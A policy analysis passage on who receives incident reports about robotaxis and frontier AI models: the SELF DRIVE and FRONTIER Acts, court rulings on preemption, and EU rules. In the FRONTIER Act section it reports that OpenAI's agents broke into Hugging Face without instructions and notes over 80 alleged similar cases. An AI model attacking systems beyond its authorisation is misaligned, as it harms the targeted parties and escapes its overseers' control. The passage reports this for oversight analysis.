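San Francisco has also turned to Congress, where Representative Kevin Mullin has introduced two bills. The *AV Safety Data Act* (2025) would require companies to send NHTSA a monthly report on every unplanned stoppage, with its coordinates and length in seconds. Companies would also report mileage by county, which the city needs to calculate rates. NHTSA would have to post all of it online, so San Francisco could read the data without any special right of access. Publication would solve the city's problem with confidentiality claims, but the data would still arrive weeks after the event.

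Mullin's second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* (2026), would require each company to keep a hotline for emergency responders and answer it within 30 seconds. A local agency could issue a "geofence notice" telling companies to keep their cars out of an area for up to 72 hours, and they would have two minutes to comply. The bill's definition of an unplanned stoppage has no minimum length, so any interference with first responders, however brief, would count.

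The second bill would give cities the power to clear driverless cars from a street at once, which California's permits don't. It would not require companies to send cities regular reports, but NHTSA would write minimum standards for how companies let responders recover data and video after a collision or stoppage. A fire chief could then ask about the car that blocked Grant Avenue, but would learn little about stops the fire department hadn't noticed. NHTSA, not the city, would enforce the law.

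The bill, H.R. 10033, went to two House committees in August, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10033* (2026). Waymo supports it. San Francisco's current fire chief, Dean Crispen, told ABC7 San Francisco that many of the practices are already in place there, so the bill may do more for cities that robotaxis are only now entering.

### Matching authority to effects

The economist Wallace Oates argued in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972) that a public service should be provided by the smallest government whose territory includes everyone who benefits from it and pays for it. Under his decentralization theorem, letting each place choose its own level of service does at least as well as imposing one level everywhere, provided the service has no effects beyond local borders and would cost no less if a central government provided it. For example, a national standard of ten minutes for clearing stalled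 cars might be too slow for a city that wants its streetcar tracks clear within three, and stricter than necessary for a city of wide boulevards that is content with fifteen.

In *Externalities and the Matching Principle* (1996), Henry Butler and Jonathan Macey argued that the area a pollution source affects should determine which level of government regulates it, and that by this measure the federal government controlled too much local pollution. Supporters of city access can make the same argument about stalled robotaxis, which seldom affect more than a few blocks or a transit line.

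However, stalls with local effects often have a national cause. Waymo was running driverless cars in 11 US cities by July 2026, Axios (2026) reported. Suppose one $2 million software change would prevent stalls that cost each of those cities $400,000 a year. A city that considered only its own streets would not find the change worth paying for in its first year, but the cities together lose $4.4 million a year, so the change is worthwhile. Oates's theorem doesn't hold when effects spill across borders like this, and the decision belongs to a government that counts the losses in all 11 cities.

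The evidence points to a national cause. Mullin's office lists interference with emergency responders in San Francisco, Austin, Phoenix, Las Vegas and Dallas (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin's *Rep. Mullin Introduces Bill to Standardize Autonomous Vehicles Protocol During Emergencies* (2026)). NHTSA saw the same pattern and, in its July letter to developers, rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases.

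Under this principle, the city should decide whether to close a street around a fire, because the closure affects a few blocks for a few hours. NHTSA should decide whether to change how the software recognizes a fire scene, because that change affects every city where the cars run. When a car stalls at a fire, both governments need to know where it stopped and for how long.

The case for giving cities access to incident reports is stronger than the case for giving them control, because two governments can read the same report without either losing anything, but they can't both have the final word on whether a street is open. The case for separate city reporting forms is much weaker, because a two-minute stall is the same event in San Francisco and Phoenix.

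Matching has its own weakness, because a city's decisions can affect people outside it. A city might ban robotaxis from a bridge to spare its residents noise and traffic, and the ban would burden commuters from the next county, who have no vote in the city. This is a reason to keep permits with the state, or at least to let it overrule a city, but not a reason to keep cities from reading incident reports.

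### The companies' objections

Companies' first objection is the work that reporting takes. When the California Public Utilities Commission was considering monthly reports, Cruise said it would have to hire people to compile them. Waymo argued that monthly reporting wasn't reasonably feasible and that real-time reporting was even less so. The commission settled on quarterly reports, partly for that reason. Giving cities those reports would add almost no work, since the companies already write them. A live feed for dispatchers would take more work.

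San Francisco is skeptical of claims that reporting is infeasible in general. The SFMTA and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority pointed out that Muni buses have carried a system since 2009 that saves video whenever a bus brakes or turns too sharply, and that 920 vehicles now use it. Robotaxi companies surely have better tools. Waymo also counted its 1,593 stops during the blackout within weeks, which suggests that the raw data are easy to collect. Interpreting the data is harder. Waymo says it takes manual review by experts, which the city has offered to do together with the companies.

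Privacy and trade secrets are more serious concerns. Cruise and Waymo claimed confidentiality for information about trips, incidents and complaints. A trip record can reveal where a rider lives, and a map of all trips would show a competitor where demand is highest. A car stalled in an intersection reveals much less, because anyone on the sidewalk can see it. The city accepts keeping personal information and genuine trade secrets confidential, but it wants the locations of stops and the license plates of company cars to be public. One compromise could be to publish where each car stopped but withhold whether it had a passenger and where the passenger was going.

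The lack of equivalent data on human drivers is a fairer complaint than the cities tend to admit. In November 2023, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress (2023) wrote to San Francisco officials that the city had published no injury crash data since the first quarter of that year. It argued that comparing local robotaxis with national averages would be misleading because crash rates vary so much from place to place. The Austin video supports the general point. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus on East Oltorf Street on January 12, and none of them prompted a federal investigation.

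A city needs a comparison with human drivers to claim that robotaxis are worse than other traffic, but not to decide where to station tow trucks or which streets to keep clear in a blackout. San Francisco could answer the objection by publishing its own crash data on time and by counting both the double-parked delivery vans and the Waymos that block its fire engines.

Finally, companies have reason to fear that cities will use the data to keep them out. San Francisco used its log of almost 600 incidents to argue for a pause in Waymo's expansion, and the Austin district used its video to demand that the cars stay off the road for about eight hours every school day. But the commission had the city's evidence when it approved Waymo's permit, and Waymo refused the district's demand. Where only the state issues permits, a city with better data can make a stronger protest but can't exclude a company.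 Companies would have more reason to worry in a state that let cities issue permits, and there they could reasonably ask for limits on how cities use the data.

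## The case for one report that several governments can read

Some members of Congress want a company to file one report with a federal agency, using one set of definitions, and to let states and perhaps cities read it. The agency would still have every report in one place and could look for rare defects. A state would learn what happened on its roads without designing its own form.

Most of the bills that would create a shared report would give states access to it but take away some of their power to demand separate reports. How much a state would lose depends on the reporting rules it has now. Texas relies on public complaints to learn how driverless vehicles behave, so it would gain a source of data and give up a power it hardly uses. California would give up a crash rule that it adopted only in April 2026. Iowa and Alabama had no reporting law for AI models, so they had to press OpenAI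 for information. California has such a law and could lose it.

### The repository in the SELF DRIVE Act

The most detailed plan of this kind is the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 (H.R. 7390). In February, Representative Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, offered a complete replacement for its text. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026) would require NHTSA to set up a National Automated Vehicle Safety Data Repository. Makers of automated driving systems (ADS), or of vehicles equipped with them, would have to report every covered crash to it. Once that duty took effect, the Standing General Order would no longer apply to vehicles with an ADS.

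A covered crash is one on a public road in which the ADS was running at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. The crash must also involve at least one of the following:

- a death
- an injury that sends someone from the scene to a hospital
- an air bag deployment
- a police report
- a struck pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- a towed vehicle

All of these except the police report already trigger a five-day report under the Standing General Order. The bill has no equivalent of the order's categories for property damage. If a robotaxi did $3,000 of damage to a parked car and nobody called the police or a tow truck, the company would not have to report it to the federal government.

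For each covered crash, the company would report the time and place, the vehicles involved, any injuries, whether a vulnerable road user was hit, and whether a local authority investigated. It would also summarize what happened and state whether the vehicle was outside its approved operating conditions. NHTSA could add other items, but the bill's list leaves out the software version, which NHTSA and California's DMV both receive now. Engineers can use it to trace several crashes to one release.

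The repository would also collect mileage, which the current federal order does not. Each company would report its total automated miles every quarter for five years, and NHTSA could extend the requirement by two years. But the bill requires only a total, so a state could not calculate its own crash rate. Suppose a company reports 60 million miles and 60 covered crashes in a quarter, or one crash per million miles, and 12 of the crashes happened in Arizona. If its cars drove 6 million miles in Arizona, the rate there was 2 per million, double the national rate. If they drove 20 million, it was 0.6 per million. Arizona would have to ask the company for its in-state mileage, which the bill would probably allow because mileage is not information about a covered crash.

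### Access "in a timely manner"

NHTSA's rule would have to include a process for "a relevant State transportation regulatory agency" to obtain information about a covered crash "in a timely manner." The bill does not define "relevant" or "timely." NHTSA could satisfy the clause with an online portal that shows each report the day it arrives, or perhaps with quarterly batches of files.

The definition of "relevant" could matter just as much. If it covers only the state where the crash happened, a state deciding whether to admit a robotaxi company could not read the confidential parts of the company's reports from elsewhere. Those reports would be the best evidence available, since the company would have no crashes yet in the deciding state.

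A city can read the reports only if one of its agencies counts as a state transportation regulatory agency, which the bill defines as a department of motor vehicles, a department of transportation, or an "equivalent State or local agency." In San Francisco, SFMTA would have a good claim to be one. The fire department would have a weak claim, although stalled cars block its engines. California's Public Utilities Commission falls somewhere in between.

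### What changed between January and February

The substitute grew out of a discussion draft by Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, which the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) sets out. Both versions have the same basic exchange of access for reporting power, but they differ on several details that matter to states:

| | January draft | February substitute |
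|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a covered crash | 20 days after the crash or 7 days after the company has notice of it, whichever is later | 30 days after the crash or 10 days after notice, whichever is later |
| Agencies in the access clause | State or local | State, in a defined term that includes local agencies |
| Whether the vehicle had started its fallback procedures | The company must report it | Not on the list |
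| List of state and local powers that would survive | None | Traffic law, registration, inspections, congestion management, insurance and others |

Because the later date always applies, the longer deadline matters most for crashes that a company knows about immediately. The current order requires those reports within five days, while the January draft would allow 20 and the substitute 30. If the company learned of a crash 60 days after it happened, the report would be due on day 67 under the January draft or day 70 under the substitute, compared with day 65 now. A driverless robotaxi company usually learns of a serious crash within minutes, so states would face the largest added delay for crashes that it could report quickly.

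Cruise employees knew by the morning of October 3, 2023, that their car had dragged a pedestrian the night before. Under the February substitute, the company's report would have been due on November 1, eight days after the DMV suspended Cruise's permits. Under the January draft, it would have been due on October 22.

A longer deadline could produce more accurate reports by giving companies time to investigate. Cruise had the video the next day, so lack of time was not the problem in its case. Neither version of the bill would require a company to update a report that later proved incomplete.

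The fallback item that disappeared from the list is also relevant to Cruise. A fallback is how a vehicle reaches a safe stop after its system fails or it leaves its approved conditions. A question about fallbacks might have prompted Cruise to describe how its car tried to pull out of traffic after the crash, though the company could have argued that pulling over after a collision did not fit the definition.

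The January draft would open the reports to "State or local" agencies but apply its confidentiality rules only to state ones. The substitute removes "local" from the access clause and adds it to the confidentiality clause. A city can keep a report secret only if it has received one, so the drafters probably still expected some cities to get them.

The substitute's main concession to states and cities is a list of powers they would keep. A city could still manage congestion on its streets and enforce traffic law against driverless cars. But the list only limits what this bill would take away, so Texas law would still bar Austin from regulating how automated vehicles operate.

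### Three events under the bill

In exchange for access, the substitute would bar states and cities from requiring manufacturers to report information about a covered crash. The ban and the federal reporting duty use the same definition, so any event outside it would remain open to state rules. Three events show how that would work, and the middle one has two possible outcomes:

| Event | Must the company report to the federal repository? | Could a state demand its own report? |
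|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi hits a cyclist | Yes | No |
| A robotaxi scrapes a parked car, and the police write a report | Yes | No |
| A robotaxi scrapes a parked car, and nobody calls the police | No | Yes |
| A robotaxi stalls for 20 minutes outside a fire station | No | Yes |

The ban covers only reports from manufacturers, so police would still investigate and report to the state after a cyclist is hit. State officials might read the police account within days but wait a month for the company's. An ordinary duty to contact the police after a crash, like Florida's, would probably remain in force as a traffic law. A state might also be able to demand a report from a fleet operator that did not make the vehicle or its driving system. That would exclude Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, because it makes its own driving system.

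After the scrape, the state's power to require the company's account could depend on whether the owner of the parked car asks for a police report. If the owner does, the scrape becomes a covered crash and the state loses that power. Otherwise, the state may demand as much detail as it likes. Police departments also differ in whether they write up minor collisions, so identical scrapes would count in one city and not in another. The police-report trigger is useful for catching crashes that looked serious to someone at the scene, but it is a poor way to divide authority between governments.

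The stall outside the fire station would not appear in the repository. California could keep collecting its reports on stoppage events, but San Francisco would still be unable to read the confidential parts. The bill would not address the city's main complaint, though it would leave the state free to fix it.

If a driver runs into the back of a stalled robotaxi and goes to the hospital, the stall becomes part of a covered crash, and the company could argue that the state may no longer demand its record of the stall. California might then have better data on harmless stalls than on those that injure people. Congress could avoid this by limiting the ban to crash reports instead of all "information about a covered crash."

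### The exception for "identical" requirements

The ban also has an exception that could undo much of it. States, but not cities, may enforce a law or requirement that is "identical" to the federal ones on the repository or on safety cases.

On a broad reading, California could keep a crash rule if it copied the federal deadlines and data fields exactly. Companies would then send the same report to the federal and state governments. California's current rule would not qualify, because it uses the terms of the June 2025 federal order, including the five-day deadline.

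On a narrow reading, the federal requirement is to report to NHTSA, so a state rule that makes companies report to the DMV is not identical, even if the reports have the same fields. Under this reading, the state could only punish companies for failing to file properly with NHTSA.

The narrow reading seems somewhat more likely. It fits the purpose of ending duplicate reports, and the right to read federal reports would matter less if every state could demand a copy. Under existing vehicle safety law, where a federal standard covers an aspect of performance, a state can keep its own standard for that aspect only if the two are identical, so that states can help enforce federal standards. But the broad reading is reasonable too, because the ban would still stop states from asking different questions. Adding a sentence to the bill would settle which reading is correct.

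Even the narrow version would be of some use to states. Under an identical state law, California might have been able to seek its own penalty for Cruise's incomplete federal reports.

### Whether a state could act on what it read

The right to read a report is less useful to a state that cannot act on its contents. Under the substitute, once a company had developed a safety case for an automated driving system, a state could not prohibit the company from selling the system or introducing it into interstate commerce. NHTSA would not have to approve the safety case, and the company would have to hand it over only if NHTSA asked. The bill does not provide for states to read the safety case.

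As written, this clause concerns the sale of vehicles. The surviving powers include authority over how vehicles operate, but only where that authority is "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of an automated driving system. When California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, it cited the car's behavior after the collision, which is a judgment about performance. Cruise could have argued that the bill blocked the suspension. The DMV could have replied that it was regulating the use of public roads and that the company's failure to disclose the dragging was a separate reason to suspend.

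A court might accept the DMV's argument, but the risk that it won't is serious enough that states should care more about this clause than about the reporting ban. If a company won, a state could learn from a report that a car had dragged a pedestrian and still have no power to take the company's cars off its streets. NHTSA would have to act, and in the Cruise case it was slower than the state.

### Trucks and the BUILD America 250 Act

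Congress has also considered reporting rules for driverless trucks in the BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870), a separate five-year, $580 billion plan for roads, transit and rail. Part of the bill covers automated commercial vehicles in interstate commerce. Peters and colleagues explain that it would direct the Department of Transportation to formalize the incident reporting that the Standing General Order now requires. The bill would also order a study of whether NHTSA's current reporting rules for automated vehicles are adequate for public safety.

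States would get much less from this bill than from the SELF DRIVE Act. The bill would confirm that federal law displaces state law on the safety of driverless trucks. Peters and colleagues list no new right for states to read crash reports among its provisions. It would add data on trucks' safety violations to a federal consumer complaint database, and a committee of industry, labor, police, insurers and others would recommend standards for collecting and keeping data. For trucks, this is closer to sending reports to a single federal recipient than to sharing them among governments.

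The two bills also overlap, though both are meant to end a patchwork of rules. The SELF DRIVE Act would end the Standing General Order for every vehicle with an ADS, including trucks, while the BUILD America 250 Act would turn the order's reporting into a permanent rule for trucks. If Congress passed both without changes, a truck developer might have to report the same serious crash within five days under one rule and within 30 under the other. The Department could probably reconcile them by regulation, and the repository rule would have to minimize duplicate information.

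### State attorneys general and the AI bills

For advanced AI models, the equivalent proposal would send reports to the Commerce Department and let state attorneys general ask for copies. It first appeared in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released in early June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They then turned the draft's rules for the most advanced models into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced with four colleagues on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

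The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) says that attorneys general could opt in to receive "all non-public information" from the draft's provisions on transparency, auditing and verification. That phrase leaves some doubt about incident reports, but the office's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* specifies that attorneys general may opt to receive those too.

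The right survived in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Attorneys general may opt in to receive the reports that developers submit on critical safety incidents. They may also receive developers' regular summaries of the catastrophic risks that arise from using their own models internally. Other parts of the system changed between June and July:

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
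|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after the incident | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the same center | 24 hours, to a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction |
| State access | Attorneys general who opt in | Attorneys general who opt in |
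| State laws it would displace | Laws on AI development, for three years | State duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting |

The FRONTIER Act would also cover more events than California's SB 53. It would require a report when someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model, even if nobody is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. Arnold and Llerena had recommended dropping the harm requirement for weight theft and loss of control.

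The Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified as a loss of control. The bill doesn't define that phrase, but hundreds of agents attacking a real company without instructions fits its ordinary meaning. The exception for tests applies only to incidents of deception, so OpenAI could not have relied on it. The company would have had 72 hours to report the incident after it had reason to believe its agents were responsible. Attorneys general in Iowa and Alabama could have read the report without a subpoena if they had opted in.

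If the bill treats loss of control as California's complaint does, OpenAI would also have had to report each of the more than 80 cases the complaint alleges. State officials would then have known about the pattern long before the lawsuit.

### Gaps in the opt-in

The right to opt in depends on regulations that the Under Secretary might never write. The bill sets a 180-day deadline for rules on safety frameworks, licensing outside auditors, and what counts as a major change to a model or framework. For the opt-in, it provides only that the Under Secretary "may" prescribe procedures. An administration that did not want to share reports could decline to write the procedures, and a state would have to go to court to argue that its right exists without them. Changing "may" to "shall" and adding a deadline would fix this.

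The bill also directs the Under Secretary to limit access to incident reports to personnel with a specific need to know. This is sensible because the reports might describe how to steal a model, but an official could cite it to give the states less than the opt-in seems to provide.

A third problem is that the most dangerous incidents might be reported only to a police force or the FBI. Developers must report to the Under Secretary within 72 hours "except as provided" in the paragraph on imminent risk, which sends the report to law enforcement instead. Read literally, this could leave the Commerce Department with no record of an incident that threatened lives. State attorneys general may receive only what developers submit to the Under Secretary, so they could miss it too. The sponsors probably meant developers to report to law enforcement first and the Under Secretary second, but the text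 as written may not require the second report.

The opt-in also changes which officials in a state see a report. California's reports now go to its Office of Emergency Services, which can warn other possible targets. Attorneys general are better placed to sue than to protect a hospital's network. The confidentiality rules would determine whether they could pass a report to the emergency office.

### What states would give up under the FRONTIER Act

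In return, states would lose their own reporting laws for advanced AI models. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the bill would stop states and cities from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas it covers, including incident reporting. The word "new" does not appear to protect existing laws, since the summary lists SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets.

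On incident reports alone, this looks like a good trade for most states. Most have no such law to give up, and they would gain a broader definition of an incident, a shorter deadline than California's and the right to sue. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, while California's SB 53 caps its penalties at $1 million. California would lose the power to adjust its own law as it learned from new incidents, and could not easily regain it if Congress stopped paying attention.

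The bill would not affect generally applicable laws, according to the same summary. California's suit against OpenAI relies on such laws, so the bill would probably not affect it.

Supporters say the bar on state laws is needed for clarity. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, quotes Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, contrasting the bill's uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork." That argument is weaker for incident reports than for other duties, because the three state laws already share one definition of an incident. But their deadlines differ, and more states could still write their own definitions.

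Opponents of the June draft objected to the loss of state AI laws in general. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Sara Nelson of the Association of Flight Attendants called the bill a "giveaway to the AI industry" and answered it with a "hard no." Their objection is less persuasive against the FRONTIER Act, which is limited to catastrophic risk and would displace state laws much less widely.

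The Examiner also raised a problem that carries over into the FRONTIER Act. An attorney general who had opted in could sue a developer for failing to report an incident, but not while the US Attorney General had a suit pending over the same violations. If the state had sued first, the federal suit would put its case on hold, and the state could resume only if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits.

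Trahan's office argued in June that having several enforcers would keep the federal government from being a "single point of failure." This is true if the federal government does nothing, because a state could then sue on its own. It is much less true if the federal government sues and settles cheaply, since the settlement could end the states' cases too. A fairer rule would let a state continue unless the federal case had obtained a comparable penalty.

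Only the federal government could order a developer to stop using a dangerous model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The Under Secretary could also order a new outside assessment of the largest developers after a critical safety incident. These powers would let federal officials follow up on incidents, which California's emergency office had limited ability to do in 2026, but they would not help state officials do the same.

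### Where the bills stand

None of these bills has passed either house of Congress:

| Bill | Furthest step | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390) | A House panel approved it 12 to 11 on February 10, 2026 | No bipartisan agreement in the Energy and Commerce Committee as of June |
| BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870) | The House transportation committee approved it 62 to 2 on May 22, 2026 | No vote in the full House as of November 6 |
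| Great American AI Act | Sponsors released a draft in June 2026 | No vote; its rules for the most advanced models became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Sponsors introduced it on July 23, 2026 | With two House committees as of early September |

The SELF DRIVE Act's supporters hoped to add it to the larger transportation package, but the package stalled. Congress instead extended existing transportation programs to December 11 (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*). The substitute would have taken effect on September 30, the same day NHTSA's repository rule was due, so any revival would need at least new dates.

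LegiScan's page on the FRONTIER Act, *US HB9925* (2026), lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors but no action since the bill was referred to the Energy and Commerce and the Science committees. Like the other bills, the bill expires when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

The November elections will change who negotiates the next versions of the bills. Democrats take control of the House in January, and as many as a third of the seats on the transportation committee may change hands. Davis (2026) writes in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* that Representative Rick Larsen, the Washington Democrat likely to lead the committee, wants to begin from this year's bill. Davis, who works for the advocacy group Transportation for America, wants the committee to abandon that bill for reasons unrelated to trucks. If Larsen prevails, the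 bill's truck provisions could return largely intact. The SELF DRIVE Act has worse prospects in its present form because it had only a one-vote margin in a Republican-led panel. A Democratic majority would probably ask for shorter deadlines, clear access for cities and better protection for state permits.

### Europe's two routes

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission sees incident reports while member states still receive reports directly. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Companies that provide high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or critical infrastructure, report to the authority of the country where the incident happened. That authority must then notify the Commission.

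Each report therefore goes first to the level of government that enforces the rules. For high-risk systems, national authorities then pass the information up to the Commission, the opposite direction from the American bills. The ordinary deadline is 15 days, but it is 10 days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

This approach has a drawback that American companies would recognize. If the same software fault caused incidents in five countries, the provider might have to notify five authorities. But all five would use the same definition of a serious incident and the same deadlines, because EU law sets both. Similarly, California's DMV asks for the same crash report that NHTSA receives, and neither government has to wait for the other to pass it along.

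## Whether federal law already bars state and local reporting duties

Carmakers want Congress to stop states and cities from imposing their own crash reporting requirements, which suggests they don't count on existing law to do it. The main federal vehicle safety statute doesn't mention state crash reports, and Congress has passed no general law on AI models. A company challenging a state reporting duty would have to persuade a court that Congress implicitly barred it.

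The argument that federal law bars state reporting duties can succeed. The Supreme Court struck down such duties in a 2000 case about oil tankers and a 2016 case about health insurance. The argument probably wouldn't succeed against California's rules for automated vehicles, and it has even less legal support against reporting duties for AI models.

### The Vehicle Safety Act's preemption clause

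NHTSA works under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, whose express preemption clause is section 30103(b) of title 49 (reproduced in Duke University, 2021). When a federal motor vehicle safety standard is in effect, the clause allows a state or city to have its own standard for the "same aspect of performance" only if it is identical to the federal one.

Suppose a federal standard required every car to be able to stop from 60 miles per hour within 220 feet. A state could not require 200 feet, but it could adopt the 220-foot rule as its own and penalize carmakers that broke it.

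Unlike a safety standard, which governs how a vehicle performs, a duty to report crashes governs what the company does after a crash. A company complies with California's crash rule by filing reports, not by changing the vehicle's parts or code.

The clause also applies only where a federal standard is in effect, and NHTSA is still planning its standard for how well automated systems drive. The Standing General Order isn't such a standard, because NHTSA issued it under section 30166, its power to gather information, not its power to set safety standards.

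Federal law would be more likely to displace a state rule that used reported data to limit how a vehicle performs. California requires testing companies to report hard braking above a certain force. If it also suspended any company with more than five such events per 1,000 miles, it would be regulating how the vehicle brakes. Once NHTSA had a standard on the same subject, the company could argue that the preemption clause displaced the limit. The duty to report the braking would probably remain in force.

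Other parts of section 30103 suggest that Congress expected state law to continue alongside the Act. According to FindLaw's *49 U.S.C. § 30103*, remedies under the Act's recall provisions add to those under state law, and meeting a federal standard doesn't exempt a company from common law liability. But neither provision mentions reports to state agencies.

In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a case under this same Act, the Supreme Court held that state law outside the express preemption clause can still be preempted if it stands in the way of a federal standard's objectives. A company challenging a state reporting duty would therefore argue implied preemption, for which its best precedent is a case about ships.

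### Washington State's reports on tanker accidents

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. Washington State, which has refineries on Puget Sound, responded with its own tanker rules. One rule required operators to report collisions, groundings, steering failures, near misses and other incidents anywhere in the world, both from the previous five years and from then on. Each report had to give the date, place and weather, list the agencies the operator had notified, and explain any known causes and the steps taken to prevent a recurrence.

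Intertanko, a trade association whose members owned or operated more than 2,000 tankers, sued. The district court upheld all the rules. The federal government joined Intertanko's side on appeal, and the appeals court upheld all the rules except the one on navigation and towing equipment. On March 6, 2000, in *United States v. Locke*, the Supreme Court struck down the reporting rule and the rules on crew training, English proficiency and staffing of the watch. The decision was unanimous, according to the opinion published by FindLaw.

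Washington argued that its reports resembled those the Coast Guard already required. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the Court, replied that federal law can override a state law even when the two match. Congress had ordered the Coast Guard to write rules on which marine casualties ships must report, and had listed the kinds to include. The Court concluded that Congress meant those rules to be the "sole source of a vessel's reporting obligations" on the matters that Washington's rule covered, and did not want every place a ship entered to add its own. Kennedy also mentioned the cost of extra reports and the risk that a ship would unknowingly break a local rule.

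The presumption that Congress does not intend to override the states' police powers did not help Washington State. Justice Kennedy refused to apply it to a subject with a long history of federal regulation, and Congress had passed laws on shipping since 1789.

The state also lost on a savings clause, a provision that preserves some state law. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 lets states impose "additional requirements" on oil spills. The Court confined those words to liability and compensation because of where Congress had placed them in the Act. States that want Congress to preserve their reporting duties should therefore ask for a clause that mentions reporting.

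### Vermont's health claims database

The second case was about health insurance claims, not accidents. Vermont required health insurers and companies that administer health plans to send it data on the claims they paid, which it put into a database for studying the cost and quality of care. Almost 20 states had or were building similar databases.

Liberty Mutual, an insurance company, paid for its own employees' health care through a plan that covered more than 80,000 people in all 50 states, only 137 of them in Vermont. In August 2011, Vermont subpoenaed records from the plan's administrator, Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, and threatened it with fines of up to $2,000 a day and a suspension of up to six months. Liberty Mutual told Blue Cross not to comply and sued Vermont.

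The plan came under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, which expressly displaces "any and all State laws" that "relate to" a benefit plan. In *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual*, decided March 1, 2016, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 2 that ERISA preempted Vermont's law as applied to ERISA plans.

Kennedy again wrote for the majority, in an opinion available on FindLaw. Benefit plans already filed annual reports with the Secretary of Labor, and he considered reporting an essential part of a uniform national system. Liberty Mutual did not have to prove that Vermont's demand had cost it anything. Federal law preempted Vermont's law despite its different purpose and the states' traditional power over public health.

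Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, argued in dissent that ERISA's reports concern a plan's finances, while Vermont wanted to know how its residents obtained care and how well it worked. She saw no evidence of a serious burden, because Blue Cross already held the data on its computers and had sent Vermont records on more than 7,000 people in 2010. Employers' self-insured plans supplied about 20 percent of the database's content, so the ruling would leave a large gap.

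Justice Stephen Breyer, who joined the majority, suggested that states could ask the Labor Department to collect the data for them or to authorize them to collect it. Ginsburg found it "unsettling" to leave states dependent on "a federal agency's grace." She contrasted this with Medicare, where a federal statute requires the health department to make claims data available to state databases.

The same disagreement arises in proposals for shared incident reports. The FRONTIER Act's optional procedures for giving reports to state attorneys general are close to the arrangement that troubled Ginsburg, while a requirement to release the reports would be closer to the Medicare rule.

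### How far the two rulings reach

Both rulings depended on federal laws that have no close equivalent for automated vehicles or AI models:

| Subject | Federal reports | Federal law on state rules | State reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil tankers | Congress ordered the Coast Guard to require them | Regulation of tankers reserved largely to the federal government | Struck down in *Locke* |
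| Employee health plans | Annual reports to the Secretary of Labor | Displaces state laws that "relate to" a plan | Struck down for these plans in *Gobeille* |
| Automated vehicles | NHTSA may require them, and does | Displaces only state standards on vehicle performance | Probably valid |
| AI models | No general duty | None | Very probably valid |

*Locke* is the more dangerous precedent for state crash reports because the Court inferred Congress's intent without an express clause on reporting. California asks companies for the same report NHTSA receives, which reduces their burden but wouldn't protect the rule from preemption if a court decided that Congress wanted a single recipient.

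There is little sign that Congress barred state reporting duties. It required the Coast Guard to write reporting rules but only allowed NHTSA to order reports. States have licensed drivers and investigated crashes throughout the history of the automobile, so California could invoke the presumption against preemption that Washington State lost. NHTSA's 2017 guidance also helps the states, because it advised them to have companies report crashes to police, and the Department of Transportation's 2026 strategy leaves their authority over the rules of the road in place.

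Washington's rule also reached accidents anywhere in the world. California's closest equivalent requires permit applicants to submit their federal crash reports from the past year, some of which may describe crashes in other states. A company challenging California's rules under *Locke* would do well to start with that requirement. The stoppage reports are much safer from such a challenge, because they concern local streets and the federal order doesn't cover stoppages.

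*Gobeille* applies less directly. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that ERISA's preemption clause may be the broadest in federal law, and a court could not easily read "aspect of performance" as if it said "relate to." The ruling is a better guide to what would happen if Congress adopted broader language, such as the SELF DRIVE Act's ban on demands for "information about a covered crash." A company could then sue a state without first showing that complying with fifty states' reporting rules had cost it money.

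Neither ruling would help an AI developer much in challenging SB 53's incident reports. Congress hasn't chosen a recipient for such reports, so the developer can't argue that it chose only one, and President Trump's voluntary framework isn't law. Drones are more like tankers because the FAA regulates flight nationwide, and in *Singer v. Newton* a federal court struck down parts of a city's drone ordinance.

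Cities face the same federal tests as states because section 30103(b) also covers "a political subdivision of a State." State law usually blocks local rules before the federal question arises, as SB 53 does for frontier models in California and S.B. 2205 does for the operation of automated vehicles in Texas.

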